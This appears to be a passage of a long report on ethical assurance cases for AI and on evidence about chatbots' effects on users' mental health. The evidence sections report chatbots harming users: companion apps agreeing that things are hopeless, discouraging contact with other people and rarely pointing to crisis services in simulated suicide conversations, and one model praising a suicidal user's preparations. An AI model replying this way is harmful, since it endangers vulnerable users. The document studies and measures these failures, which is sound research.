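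Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful participants from dominating the discussion. But they do not say who decides whether an objection is reasonable. If the taxi drivers turn down the retraining and still oppose the service, somebody has to judge whether their objection is reasonable. HSE can reject a safety case for an oil platform, but no one has a similar power to reject an ethical case of this kind.

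### A trial on Dora

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first application of PRAISE to a real system, Dora, the assistant that phones NHS patients. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora by then. Its best-established job is to call people after cataract surgery and find out who needs to see a clinician. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist thought needed attention and cleared 86% of the others.

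A rough calculation shows why it matters who receives the benefits and who bears the risks. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients need to see a clinician. At those rates, Dora would flag 94 of them and miss 6. Of the other 900, it would clear 774 and wrongly flag 126. Clinicians would then see 220 people instead of 1,000, and 43% of them would need to be there, compared with 10% before. The hospital gains time, and 774 patients avoid an appointment. Six patients go without care they need, and clinicians see fewer patients but have a much more demanding caseload.

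An accuracy test counts missed patients but does not cover the clinicians' work. Kaas and colleagues found risks to clinicians, especially to their autonomy, and describe some of the insights as unexpected. This is encouraging, because one of Porter and colleagues' criteria for success was that PRAISE should identify issues that other methods miss. However, nobody applied another method to Dora for comparison, and a HAZOP that included the clinicians might have identified the same concern.

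The trial was also small, with four workshops whose participants were the paper's six authors. Three of them worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, and the other three had helped to write PRAISE. Kaas and colleagues call the results interim and say they were planning workshops with a wider range of people. The narrow range of participants matters more for PRAISE than for an ordinary hazard analysis, because PRAISE's top claim is about what the people affected could reasonably reject, and the six authors can only guess what a 76-year-old patient would object to.

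### Ethical assurance

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, leave the choice of ethical goal to the project team. The team reflects on what the project should achieve, acts to achieve it, and justifies the claim that it has done so. The team repeats these steps from planning until the system is retired.

Their example is a tool that ranks patients arriving at a hospital by how likely they are to deteriorate. The top claim could be that its use by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting helps to advance health equity, with health equity defined. "The tool is fair" would be too vague. The team then adds claims about the tool and about how it ran the project, which might include that independent experts checked the training data for bias, or that staff can challenge the tool's rankings. Each claim that isn't obvious needs evidence, such as the experts' report.

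Burr and Leslie also ask for a "warrant", the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the team adjusts the tool to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness, and tests confirm that it does. The results do not show that this was the right measure for the hospital. The team could supply the warrant by explaining that a representative group of patients and experts had discussed the options and chosen this measure.

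Like many of Burr and Leslie's example claims, this warrant rests on how the team made the decision. A careful process makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee one. The makers of the companion app could truthfully claim that they consulted psychologists, trained their staff and published an ethics policy, even if their users kept losing friends. Burr and Leslie accept that a claim about expert consultation is not enough on its own, but their structure does not require a team to include a measured outcome. A reviewer of the delivery robot, by contrast, would not accept the minutes of a design meeting in place of a braking test.

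### Patterns for mental health technology

The Turing researchers later wrote two patterns for digital mental health technology, such as therapy apps, after workshops with people who use or work with it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* divides fairness and explainability into four arguments each:

| Goal | Argument | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Bias mitigation | It looked for biases openly enough for others to judge whether it covered the important ones |
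| Fairness | Non-exclusion | The design does not shut people out or leave some with an inferior service |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination | The system does not treat protected groups worse, and the team can defend its statistical measures |
| Fairness | Equitable impact | The benefits last and reach the people who most need them |
| Explainability | Transparency and accountability | The team has recorded who is responsible, why it chose the data and who paid for the project |
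| Explainability | Responsible governance | It involved the people affected and can explain the system in accessible language |
| Explainability | Informed decisions | Users can understand an outcome and challenge it |
| Explainability | Sustainable impact | The explanations remain useful over time |

Consultation can add claims, such as the one about funding, that an engineer might not have thought of as part of explainability. Workshop participants who had used these technologies cared about conflicts of interest.

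Equitable impact is the argument closest to social safety. It covers benefits that fade and harms that build up, such as anxiety that worsens with long use. It also covers the case where an app helps no group at all, which a narrower test for discrimination would miss because the app treats every group equally.

Neither pattern specifies what evidence a team should provide. The Alan Turing Institute explains that the right evidence depends on the product and its users, and that developers and regulators should be free to decide as standards develop. This makes the patterns flexible, but one company could support "the benefits last" with a year-long trial and another with a survey of satisfied customers. Both cases would have the same structure, and only a reviewer who understood clinical evidence would notice how much the evidence differed.

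The Turing method is now called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance and has its own open-source software. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, used it on a digital twin of British airspace, a computer model for training and testing AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the model is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They left ethics, safety, security and explainability for a later, extended case. They do not yet claim to have assured the model, because they still have to produce the evidence that the case sets out. Starting with accuracy is reasonable for a research tool, but the trial doesn't show how well the method handles an ethical claim.

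### HUDERAC

The Turing Institute's original proposal for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's risk assessment method, ended with an assurance case called HUDERAC. Leslie, Burr and colleagues designed it to show what a team had done about the harms it found earlier in the process (*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, 2021). The goals are safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and proper handling of data. The team breaks each goal into properties, makes a claim about each relevant property and attaches evidence. The properties of fairness, for example, include bias mitigation, diversity, non-discrimination and equality.

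Leslie and colleagues give a good example of weak evidence. A team claims that the people affected approved of its design and cites a consultation report. According to the report, the team posted the plans to people, gave them a week to object and counted silence as approval. A hurried reviewer might accept the claim because the team cites a report, but the report gives little reason to believe it.

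Despite its name, HUDERAC has no separate goal for democracy or the rule of law. Leslie and colleagues expect the other goals to protect them, for instance because explanations help people make their own decisions. But a political group could still use a language model that is reliable, secure and protective of personal data to write thousands of false stories about an election. To address that harm, a team would have to take it from the earlier impact assessment and write its own claim about voters or the election, with little guidance from the template.

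HUDERAC did not become one of the four main elements of HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024. A team can still write an assurance case, but it can complete all four elements by listing risks and remedies, without a structured argument that the remedies are enough.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines ethical and technical arguments in one case. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. PRAISE forms the top layer. Below it, a safety argument for each AI system covers the system's hazards in its actual setting. The bottom layer contains arguments about the models inside the system. For a general-purpose model, the claim is that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, either because the model cannot cause them or because controls reduce the risk.

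Joining the layers lets a reviewer trace a harm down to a decision about the software. One of their examples is a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers gave the model information about relative changes in dose and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8%. A reviewer can follow each step from the patient harm to this test result, and can see that the new model still recommends large changes more than twice as often as clinicians made them.

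The companion app's makers could try to build a similar chain. They might start with a harm, the loss of friendships, then require the app never to discourage a user from leaving, train it to comply, and test it with hundreds of scripted goodbyes. If the app passed every test, they would have shown that it doesn't discourage users from leaving, but not that those users keep their friends. The sepsis argument works because doctors already knew that sudden changes of dose could hurt patients. Nobody has established as firmly that the way a chatbot says goodbye affects a user's friendships a year later.

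Some ethical norms are easier than others to turn into requirements. Habli and colleagues discuss a robot that helps people dress at home and also controls their curtains, heating and lights. Its designers might write a rule that the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. Software can check such rules for conflicts, and testers can check whether the robot obeys them. This works when people can state in advance what respectful behaviour is, which is easier for opening curtains than for comforting someone after a quarrel.

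Each of these examples comes from a different system, so none shows a complete BIG argument from the ethical claim at the top to the model tests at the bottom. Habli and colleagues themselves say that case studies are urgently needed.

Researchers also disagree about whether ethics belongs above safety. *E-LENS*, which builds an ethics case from users' requirements, treats the argument about a model as one component of a wider argument for the safety of the whole system. If ethics is at the top, a reviewer can reject a system that meets every safety requirement because it distributes risks unfairly, whereas if safety is at the top, unfairness may count only where it makes the system less safe. Starting from users' requirements would leave out the friends of the companion app's user, as EHAZOP's guide words do.

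*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that tie claims to explicit baselines and to measurements taken while the system is in use. Porter and colleagues had warned that teams using PRAISE might struggle to find baselines. The companion app's makers can use a template as a reminder to name a baseline, but they still have to work out what it should be.

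### The four structures compared

| Structure | Top claim | How it breaks down | Evidence expected | Who judges | Use on a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | Nobody affected could reasonably reject the system's use | Benefits, harms and autonomy, then their just distribution | Likelihood and importance of each effect for each group, with monitoring; measures left open | The people affected or their representatives, with a team from several disciplines | Dora, with interim results |
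| Ethical assurance and the Turing patterns | The system achieves a stated goal, such as fairness | Claims about the system and the way the team ran the project | Project documents and test results; the patterns prescribe none | Whoever receives the case, such as the people affected, auditors or regulators | The successor method's airspace trial concerned a research tool and no ethical claim |
| HUDERAC | The system achieves goals such as safety and fairness | A list of properties for each goal | Records, test results and reports of consultations | The people affected, buyers and regulators | A proposal with a template and sample claims |
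| BIG | The PRAISE claim, supported by claims that the systems and models are safe | Ethical, system and model layers | The evidence for PRAISE, plus hazard analyses, tests and audits | The people affected or their representatives, and those who sign off safety cases | Separate examples for different layers |

### What would count as acceptance?

Engineers may call a method "accepted" because a standard sets it out, a regulator requires it, real approvals have depended on it, or people have improved it after it failed. Safety cases for physical systems meet all four criteria, largely because of accidents. Habli and colleagues trace their use in the British nuclear industry to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash led to their use on the railways, the Piper Alpha explosion to their use on oil platforms, and the Grenfell Tower fire to their use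 in high-rise housing. The loss of a Nimrod aircraft exposed weaknesses in safety cases themselves.

Even so, acceptance does not prove that a method works. Habli and colleagues say that industries have adopted safety cases because the approach looks sensible. The four tests still show how much outside scrutiny a method has survived.

No standard or regulator appears to require PRAISE, and Dora did not need it to enter service. Dora had a UKCA mark, the British product marking, as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. In most places its use also fell under two NHS standards for clinical safety. Hospitals were already using the system routinely when the workshops took place, so its approval did not depend on the workshops' findings.

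The Turing patterns are in a similar position. According to the Institute, the form the NHS used to assess digital health products covered clinical safety, data protection, security and the ability to work with other systems, but not fairness or explainability. A therapy app could therefore meet the form's requirements without an argument about either. The Turing method draws on GSN, whose published standard covers how to set out a claim and its evidence but does not define what makes a therapy app fair.

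HUDERAC came closest to official adoption because it was written for the Council of Europe, but it was left out of HUDERIA's main elements. The BIG argument does best on these tests, but only for its lower layers, which use the kinds of hazard analysis and safety requirements that regulators already know. Its ethical layer is PRAISE, which is no better tested for being attached to a familiar safety argument.

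None of the four structures has been through an inquiry like Nimrod's, in which investigators compared an approved case with the harm that followed. Such an inquiry would be possible only after someone had relied on a case built on one of these structures to approve a system. According to Burr and Leslie, it is hard to tell whether even ordinary safety cases work, because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare and industries write them in very different ways.

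Rarity may be less of an obstacle for ethical cases, because missed patients, unfair rankings and overworked clinicians are common enough to count. If a dozen hospital trusts planned to adopt a system like Dora, researchers could ask six, chosen at random, to complete PRAISE first. The researchers could then compare missed complications, complaints and staff workload between the two groups. Twelve trusts would be too few to detect a small benefit, but the comparison would show whether PRAISE led hospitals to change anything.

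### Can an ethical claim be divided up?

Splitting a safety claim into parts works best when the parts are fairly independent. The delivery robot's makers can test its brakes and battery separately. The parts of an ethical claim may be harder to separate. The companion app comforts its user because it is always available and never impatient, and those same qualities may make her friends seem like hard work. A team that recorded the comfort as a benefit and the lost friendships as a hazard could argue well for each claim without noticing that reducing the hazard might remove the benefit.

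PRAISE partly allows for this. The team first makes separate arguments about benefits, harms and autonomy, then considers all three together under justice. But this final step is a discussion, so the separate arguments cannot guarantee the top claim, which depends on how well the discussion goes.

Some ethicists object to starting from principles because they think each hard case is unique and people should reason about it by comparing it with familiar ones. Porter and colleagues reply that the two approaches can complement each other, and that their pattern is a starting point for judgement, not a checklist. They consider the four principles a promising basis for an ethical argument, but neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

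That modesty is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the argument. An ethics case needs a claim that its principles are complete enough, just as a safety case needs one about its list of hazards. For example, many people would reasonably reject the AI judge that reaches accurate verdicts without any legitimate authority, so it fails the top claim of PRAISE. The supporting claim about informed consent comes closest to explaining why, but Porter and colleagues accept that trusted regulators may consent on behalf of people who can't. If a regulator consented for every defendant, a team could satisfy the supporting claims even though nobody had the right to appoint the judge.

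### Judgements hidden in the diagram

A neat diagram can also make a disputed decision look technical. One such decision in PRAISE is how to divide people into groups. In the earlier example, the companion app relieved 60 users of severe loneliness but caused it in 30 others. If the makers treat all users as one group, that group receives a large benefit along with the risk, so the app satisfies the rule that no group should bear only risk. If they separate the 100 users who would have been severely lonely without the app from the other 900, the 900 bear all the new risk of severe loneliness and get little from the app except entertainment. The same app might then be unacceptable unless its makers changed it or compensated those users.

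Burr and Leslie would reply that writing an argument down lets people challenge such choices. They cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that people can place trust well only if they can actively check one another's claims. A critic who saw the diagram could ask the makers to separate the two groups, and Burr and Leslie regard this openness to revision as a strength. They respond similarly to the charge of "ethics washing" (using ethical language to cover up bad practice), arguing that an unconvincing argument is easier to expose once its steps are visible.

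The reply works only if critics can see the case and have time to study it. A company may keep its evidence secret for commercial or privacy reasons, or publish so much that nobody can find the weak point. Burr and Leslie suggest independent auditors for sensitive evidence and simpler versions of the case for the public. They also blame the Nimrod failure partly on the culture of the organisation that produced the safety case, a problem that better notation cannot fix.

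Luke Munn makes the more basic complaint that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer the charge of meaninglessness by defining their terms and giving people a place to argue about trade-offs. They answer the charge of toothlessness by predicting that companies will take ethical frameworks seriously because the frameworks increasingly inform regulation. So far, that prediction has not come true for PRAISE.

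Others worry that these methods are too demanding, especially for small organisations. Burr and Leslie respond that a team can reuse documents it already has to produce, and that a very low-risk project may need only a short record of its reasoning. This response is fair for many products, but somebody has to decide which projects are low-risk before the full analysis, and at that stage a companion app might well have looked like harmless entertainment.

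### Harms in the supply chain

An ethics case can also be too narrow because it starts when the product reaches its users. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) argues that most AI assurance concentrates on harm to individuals from systems in use. Such assurance tends to overlook harm to groups and societies, and harm done while companies obtain materials, collect data and train models. The paper cites an estimate that more than 40,000 children work in cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which supplies over 70% of the world's cobalt. It also describes how AI companies outsource data labelling and the rating of answers to low-income countries such as Kenya.

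Many of these harms are physical or environmental and so fall outside social safety, but others, such as distress among workers who have to read disturbing material all day, fall within it. Thomas and colleagues warn that a system could be labelled "ethical" even if its makers ignored all of these harms.

The objection applies less to PRAISE than to most methods. Porter and colleagues include supply-chain exploitation and environmental damage among the robo-taxi's risks. They ask whether a team should consider miners and people affected years later, and they warn that a narrow scope can become "wilful myopia". But they leave the question open for each team to decide, so a robo-taxi operator could complete every part of the pattern while considering only effects within its city.

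Thomas and colleagues recommend impact assessments, audits, certification and pressure from investors, which industries with longer experience of supply chains already use. They acknowledge that most of these tools are immature or poorly applied in the early stages of AI development. An assurance case could include the results of these tools as evidence, but the company writing it would often depend on suppliers it cannot inspect. Burr and Leslie suggest dividing a case into modules and using "assurance contracts" to make each supplier legally accountable for its own claims. A city council buying a fleet of taxis might be able to insist on such a contract, but the small company behind a companion app would find it much harder to get one from the developer of the language model it uses.

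## What evidence shows whether a chatbot harms its users' minds?

An assurance case needs evidence for its claims. If the companion app's makers claim that it does not damage its users' minds, they could cite randomised trials, tests on simulated users, records of real conversations, or the small number of reported tragedies. Researchers have published much evidence of these kinds since 2025, and the results seem to contradict one another. In trials, chatbots barely change people's mental health on average, but in some simulations a third or more of the conversations leave the simulated user worse off.

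### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned each person a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

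By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

Comparisons between the conditions are more informative. People who discussed personal topics ended up lonelier than people who chose their own topics, by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. That is roughly 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the 0.1 shift in distress that hardly anyone would notice. The personal-topics group was also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because they adjust for the time people spent talking, which differed between conditions.

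The most worrying result is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't decide how long anyone talked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Loneliness may therefore have led to the longer conversations rather than resulted from them. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a relationship breaking down in the second week. To separate the two explanations, they would have to assign the amount of use, perhaps by capping the daily time of some heavy users chosen at random.

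A second paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), looks at whom people want to talk to. At the start, participants said whether they would take a personal problem to an AI system, a human or both. According to the full title, chatbot support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. This matters for the companion app because people might start taking their problems elsewhere long before they lose a friend.

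### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users wanted company more than the other group did after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

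Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the usual sample-size calculation, groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A company that cited the result as proof of safety would be greatly overstating it.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that users with a strong desire to connect tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that users who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The paper's abstract calls this a possible cause for concern, but these users also rated the effects as more positive. A separate questionnaire on social health showed no link with how humanlike users found the chatbot, so Replika may have helped them, or they may have credited it because they liked it.

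### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report two much larger linked trials, with 3,534 British adults in total. They added a "steering vector" to the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to set its warmth at five levels. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and gradually disclosed more about itself.

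In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After four weeks, people with warm versions had the same emotional health on average as people with cold ones (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Unlike the Replika result, this rules out even a fairly small average effect. But harm within that interval could still matter across a large population. On the bell curve used earlier for distress scores, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would mean about 280,000 more people who are ill for every 100 million users. The result also does not show how either version compares with no chatbot.

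People who discussed their emotions with the chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics were better off and those who discussed emotions were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing emotions failed to help people rather than directly harmed them, though they had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-conversation trial.

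Attachment changed more than health did. At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Users of the warm versions still felt sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. After the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation.

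Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, but it is the kind of early sign a company could monitor.

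The most appealing version was only moderately warm, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most attractive. The imagined company that kept choosing whichever version of its app held users longest would make a similar mistake.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some experiments show clear short-term benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, apparently because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, but the human pairs had briefly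 met in person first, which may explain some of the difference.

A chatbot with a narrow purpose may do better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial, planned for 220 adults, in which a chatbot helped people rethink their beliefs about a relationship that had ended. A single session produced a sustained fall in distress, and the main measurement was taken after seven days. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so an hour with a sympathetic friend or a good workbook might have helped as much.

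Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, over their first four weeks. They regard their findings as preliminary support for such tools. Three of the four authors were affiliated with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study also had no comparison group, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have felt better a month later without Ash.

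The same weakness makes apparent harm hard to interpret. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 people used role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Participants who began with few problems stayed fairly stable. Those who began more depressed, lonely or anxious felt some relief while using the companions, but some became more depressed after they stopped. The companions may have harmed them, stopping may have removed something that helped, or some of them might have got worse anyway.

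### Simulated patients

No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so several teams have used software to simulate the users instead.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four popular characters on Character.AI, including a possessive demon and a domineering chief executive. GPT-4o, a language model, played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. It filled in a clinical questionnaire in character before and after each conversation, and the researchers counted any rise in the score as deterioration.

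The paper's abstract reports deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations. No human users took part, though people sometimes repeat the figure as if they had. It corresponds to 33 of 96 conversations with simulated depressed patients, in one of two conversational styles. It is the lowest of six averages in the paper, and the highest, for delusions, is 94.8%.

The paper counted any rise, even a single point on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. A five-point rise, which clinicians regard as meaningful, was much rarer. It occurred in at most 8.3% of conversations for five of the six combinations of character and style that the paper lists, and in 29.2% for the sixth, the chief executive in one style. A later experiment in the paper gives 9.4% for that sixth combination, so the rates may not be very stable. The paper also had no simulated patients who talked to a harmless character,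 so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the way GPT-4o portrays a patient after a gloomy conversation.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, with the symptoms getting worse from stage to stage, and the researchers sent these messages to four models. A smaller model judged whether each reply would make harm more or less likely.

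It judged that 37% of the replies made matters worse, but the models differed widely. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 86.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model people often use for role play. Early signs of trouble were harder to handle than obvious emergencies. GPT-5 made things worse in 20.8% of replies at the earliest stage of a crisis and in 6.9% at the fourth. When a suicidal user in one scenario mentioned having put bills on automatic payment and left important papers in a folder for a niece, Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical.

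GPT-5 had written the simulated users' messages beforehand, so the users deteriorated whatever the chatbot said. "Worsens" means that the judge disapproved of a reply, not that the reply changed anyone's condition. The judge also had a description of the scenario, including the expected harm, whereas the chatbot saw only the conversation. Knowing the expected harm makes a detail such as a folder of papers look much more ominous.

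### Companion apps in a suicidal crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots through the interfaces the public uses, because a model can behave differently inside a product, where the company adds its own instructions. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour such as agreeing that things were hopeless or discouraging contact with other people.

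| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in almost half of their conversations. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still gave many harmful replies. The companion apps often responded warmly but seldom directed users to crisis services.

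The gap between the products also widened when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. The share of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least five flags fell from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may simply react more strongly to explicit messages.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but a single model applied them, and a different judge might have been more lenient. The results also describe the products only as they were in mid-2026. Companies update companion apps without announcing a new version, so they could not rely on these results for later versions.

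### How far do simulated users predict real ones?

Simulations give the best evidence about what a chatbot will say, because only the user is simulated and the chatbot is real. If a simulated message resembles one a person might send, the reply probably resembles the one that person would receive. Simulations are therefore useful for comparing products and for finding dangerous replies before a vulnerable user receives them.

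Tests with simulated users give much weaker evidence about what happens to real users. A real person might laugh at the possessive demon, close the app or phone a friend, but a simulated patient stays until the script ends. Qiu and colleagues built their simulated patients with a method designed for training therapists, and a patient convincing enough for that purpose can still get worse far more often than a real one would. Carmakers can learn from crash-test dummies because researchers have matched the forces on a dummy to injuries in people. Simulated users' scores must be similarly matched to outcomes in real people before anyone treats them as a rate of harm.

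Qiu and colleagues call for real-world validation, and Liao and colleagues suggest using transcripts from crisis services. Researchers could also check simulated users against the trials by having them talk to Kirk and colleagues' five versions for 20 sessions and seeing whether, like the real participants, they come to prefer moderate warmth, lose interest over time and end the month in the same emotional health. If a third of the simulated users became ill, the simulator would be useless for estimating harm, though it might still be good at provoking bad replies.

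### What developers count

Developers can see far more real conversations than any researcher. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of crisis, which appear in The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025):

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
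| Explicit indicators of suicidal intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot in place of real-world support | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users the month before, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000.

These are counts of people in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal without it, and some may have written to it because they had no one else to tell. A rising rate could mean either that the chatbot was making people ill or that more ill people were turning to it for help.

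Small errors can also distort such low rates. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1% even if no user were ill, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. A detector would also miss users who hide their distress. The user figures cover a single week, so they don't show how many people have a crisis over a year.

OpenAI also measures ChatGPT's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. The Star reports a smaller drop in undesired replies, 39–52%,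 when experts compared the new model with GPT-4o. These figures measure how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's rules and don't show whether users fared better.

Long conversations may be a weak point. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needs to improve. OpenAI has also had trouble reviewing the conversations it already collects. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not get through all the disturbing conversations it was supposed to review.

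### Conversations that users donate

Outside researchers have to ask users for their chats. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversation histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, leaving out pure role play. Three to five people read each history and marked any of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance. They separately marked harms linked to the chatbot in the conversation.

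They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence, so the 63.2% doesn't measure how many users rely too much on their companions. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy", followed by telling it about one's private life. More serious signs were rare. Five histories contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people, and one showed the user compulsively returning to the app.

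The behaviours were also very unevenly spread. Five histories contained about 61% of the messages the readers marked, so almost no user would be close to the average.

The 10.5% could be too high or too low for companion users in general. Of the 303 people in the original survey, only 167 agreed to share their chats, and those with the most painful conversations may have been the least willing. Chat histories also show only what users type, so chatbots may have displaced human relationships in more cases than the one the readers found.

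Software could do some of this reading. Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in tests where one message in five was a true example. The behaviours are much rarer in real chats, so more of a detector's alarms would be false. Every model missed the other two behaviours, compulsive return and not needing other people, which the companion app's makers would most want to catch. There were only six examples of these two altogether, too few to show whether a model could learn to recognise them.

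### Case reports and lawsuits

In late 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, was sleeping badly and feeling anxious. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her case shows that a chatbot can be the only recipient of a warning that could have prompted someone to act, but not whether she would have told a person if ChatGPT had not existed.

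Sometimes the causal chain is clearer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' collection of cases includes that of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who believed that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. He set out to meet her, fell on the way, and later died of his injuries. He would have had no reason to go without the chatbot. A single case like this can show that a type of harm is possible and how it happens.

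Individual cases cannot show how common the harm is. Suppose 10 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 800 million chatbot users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have had troubling conversations with one. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower that number, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

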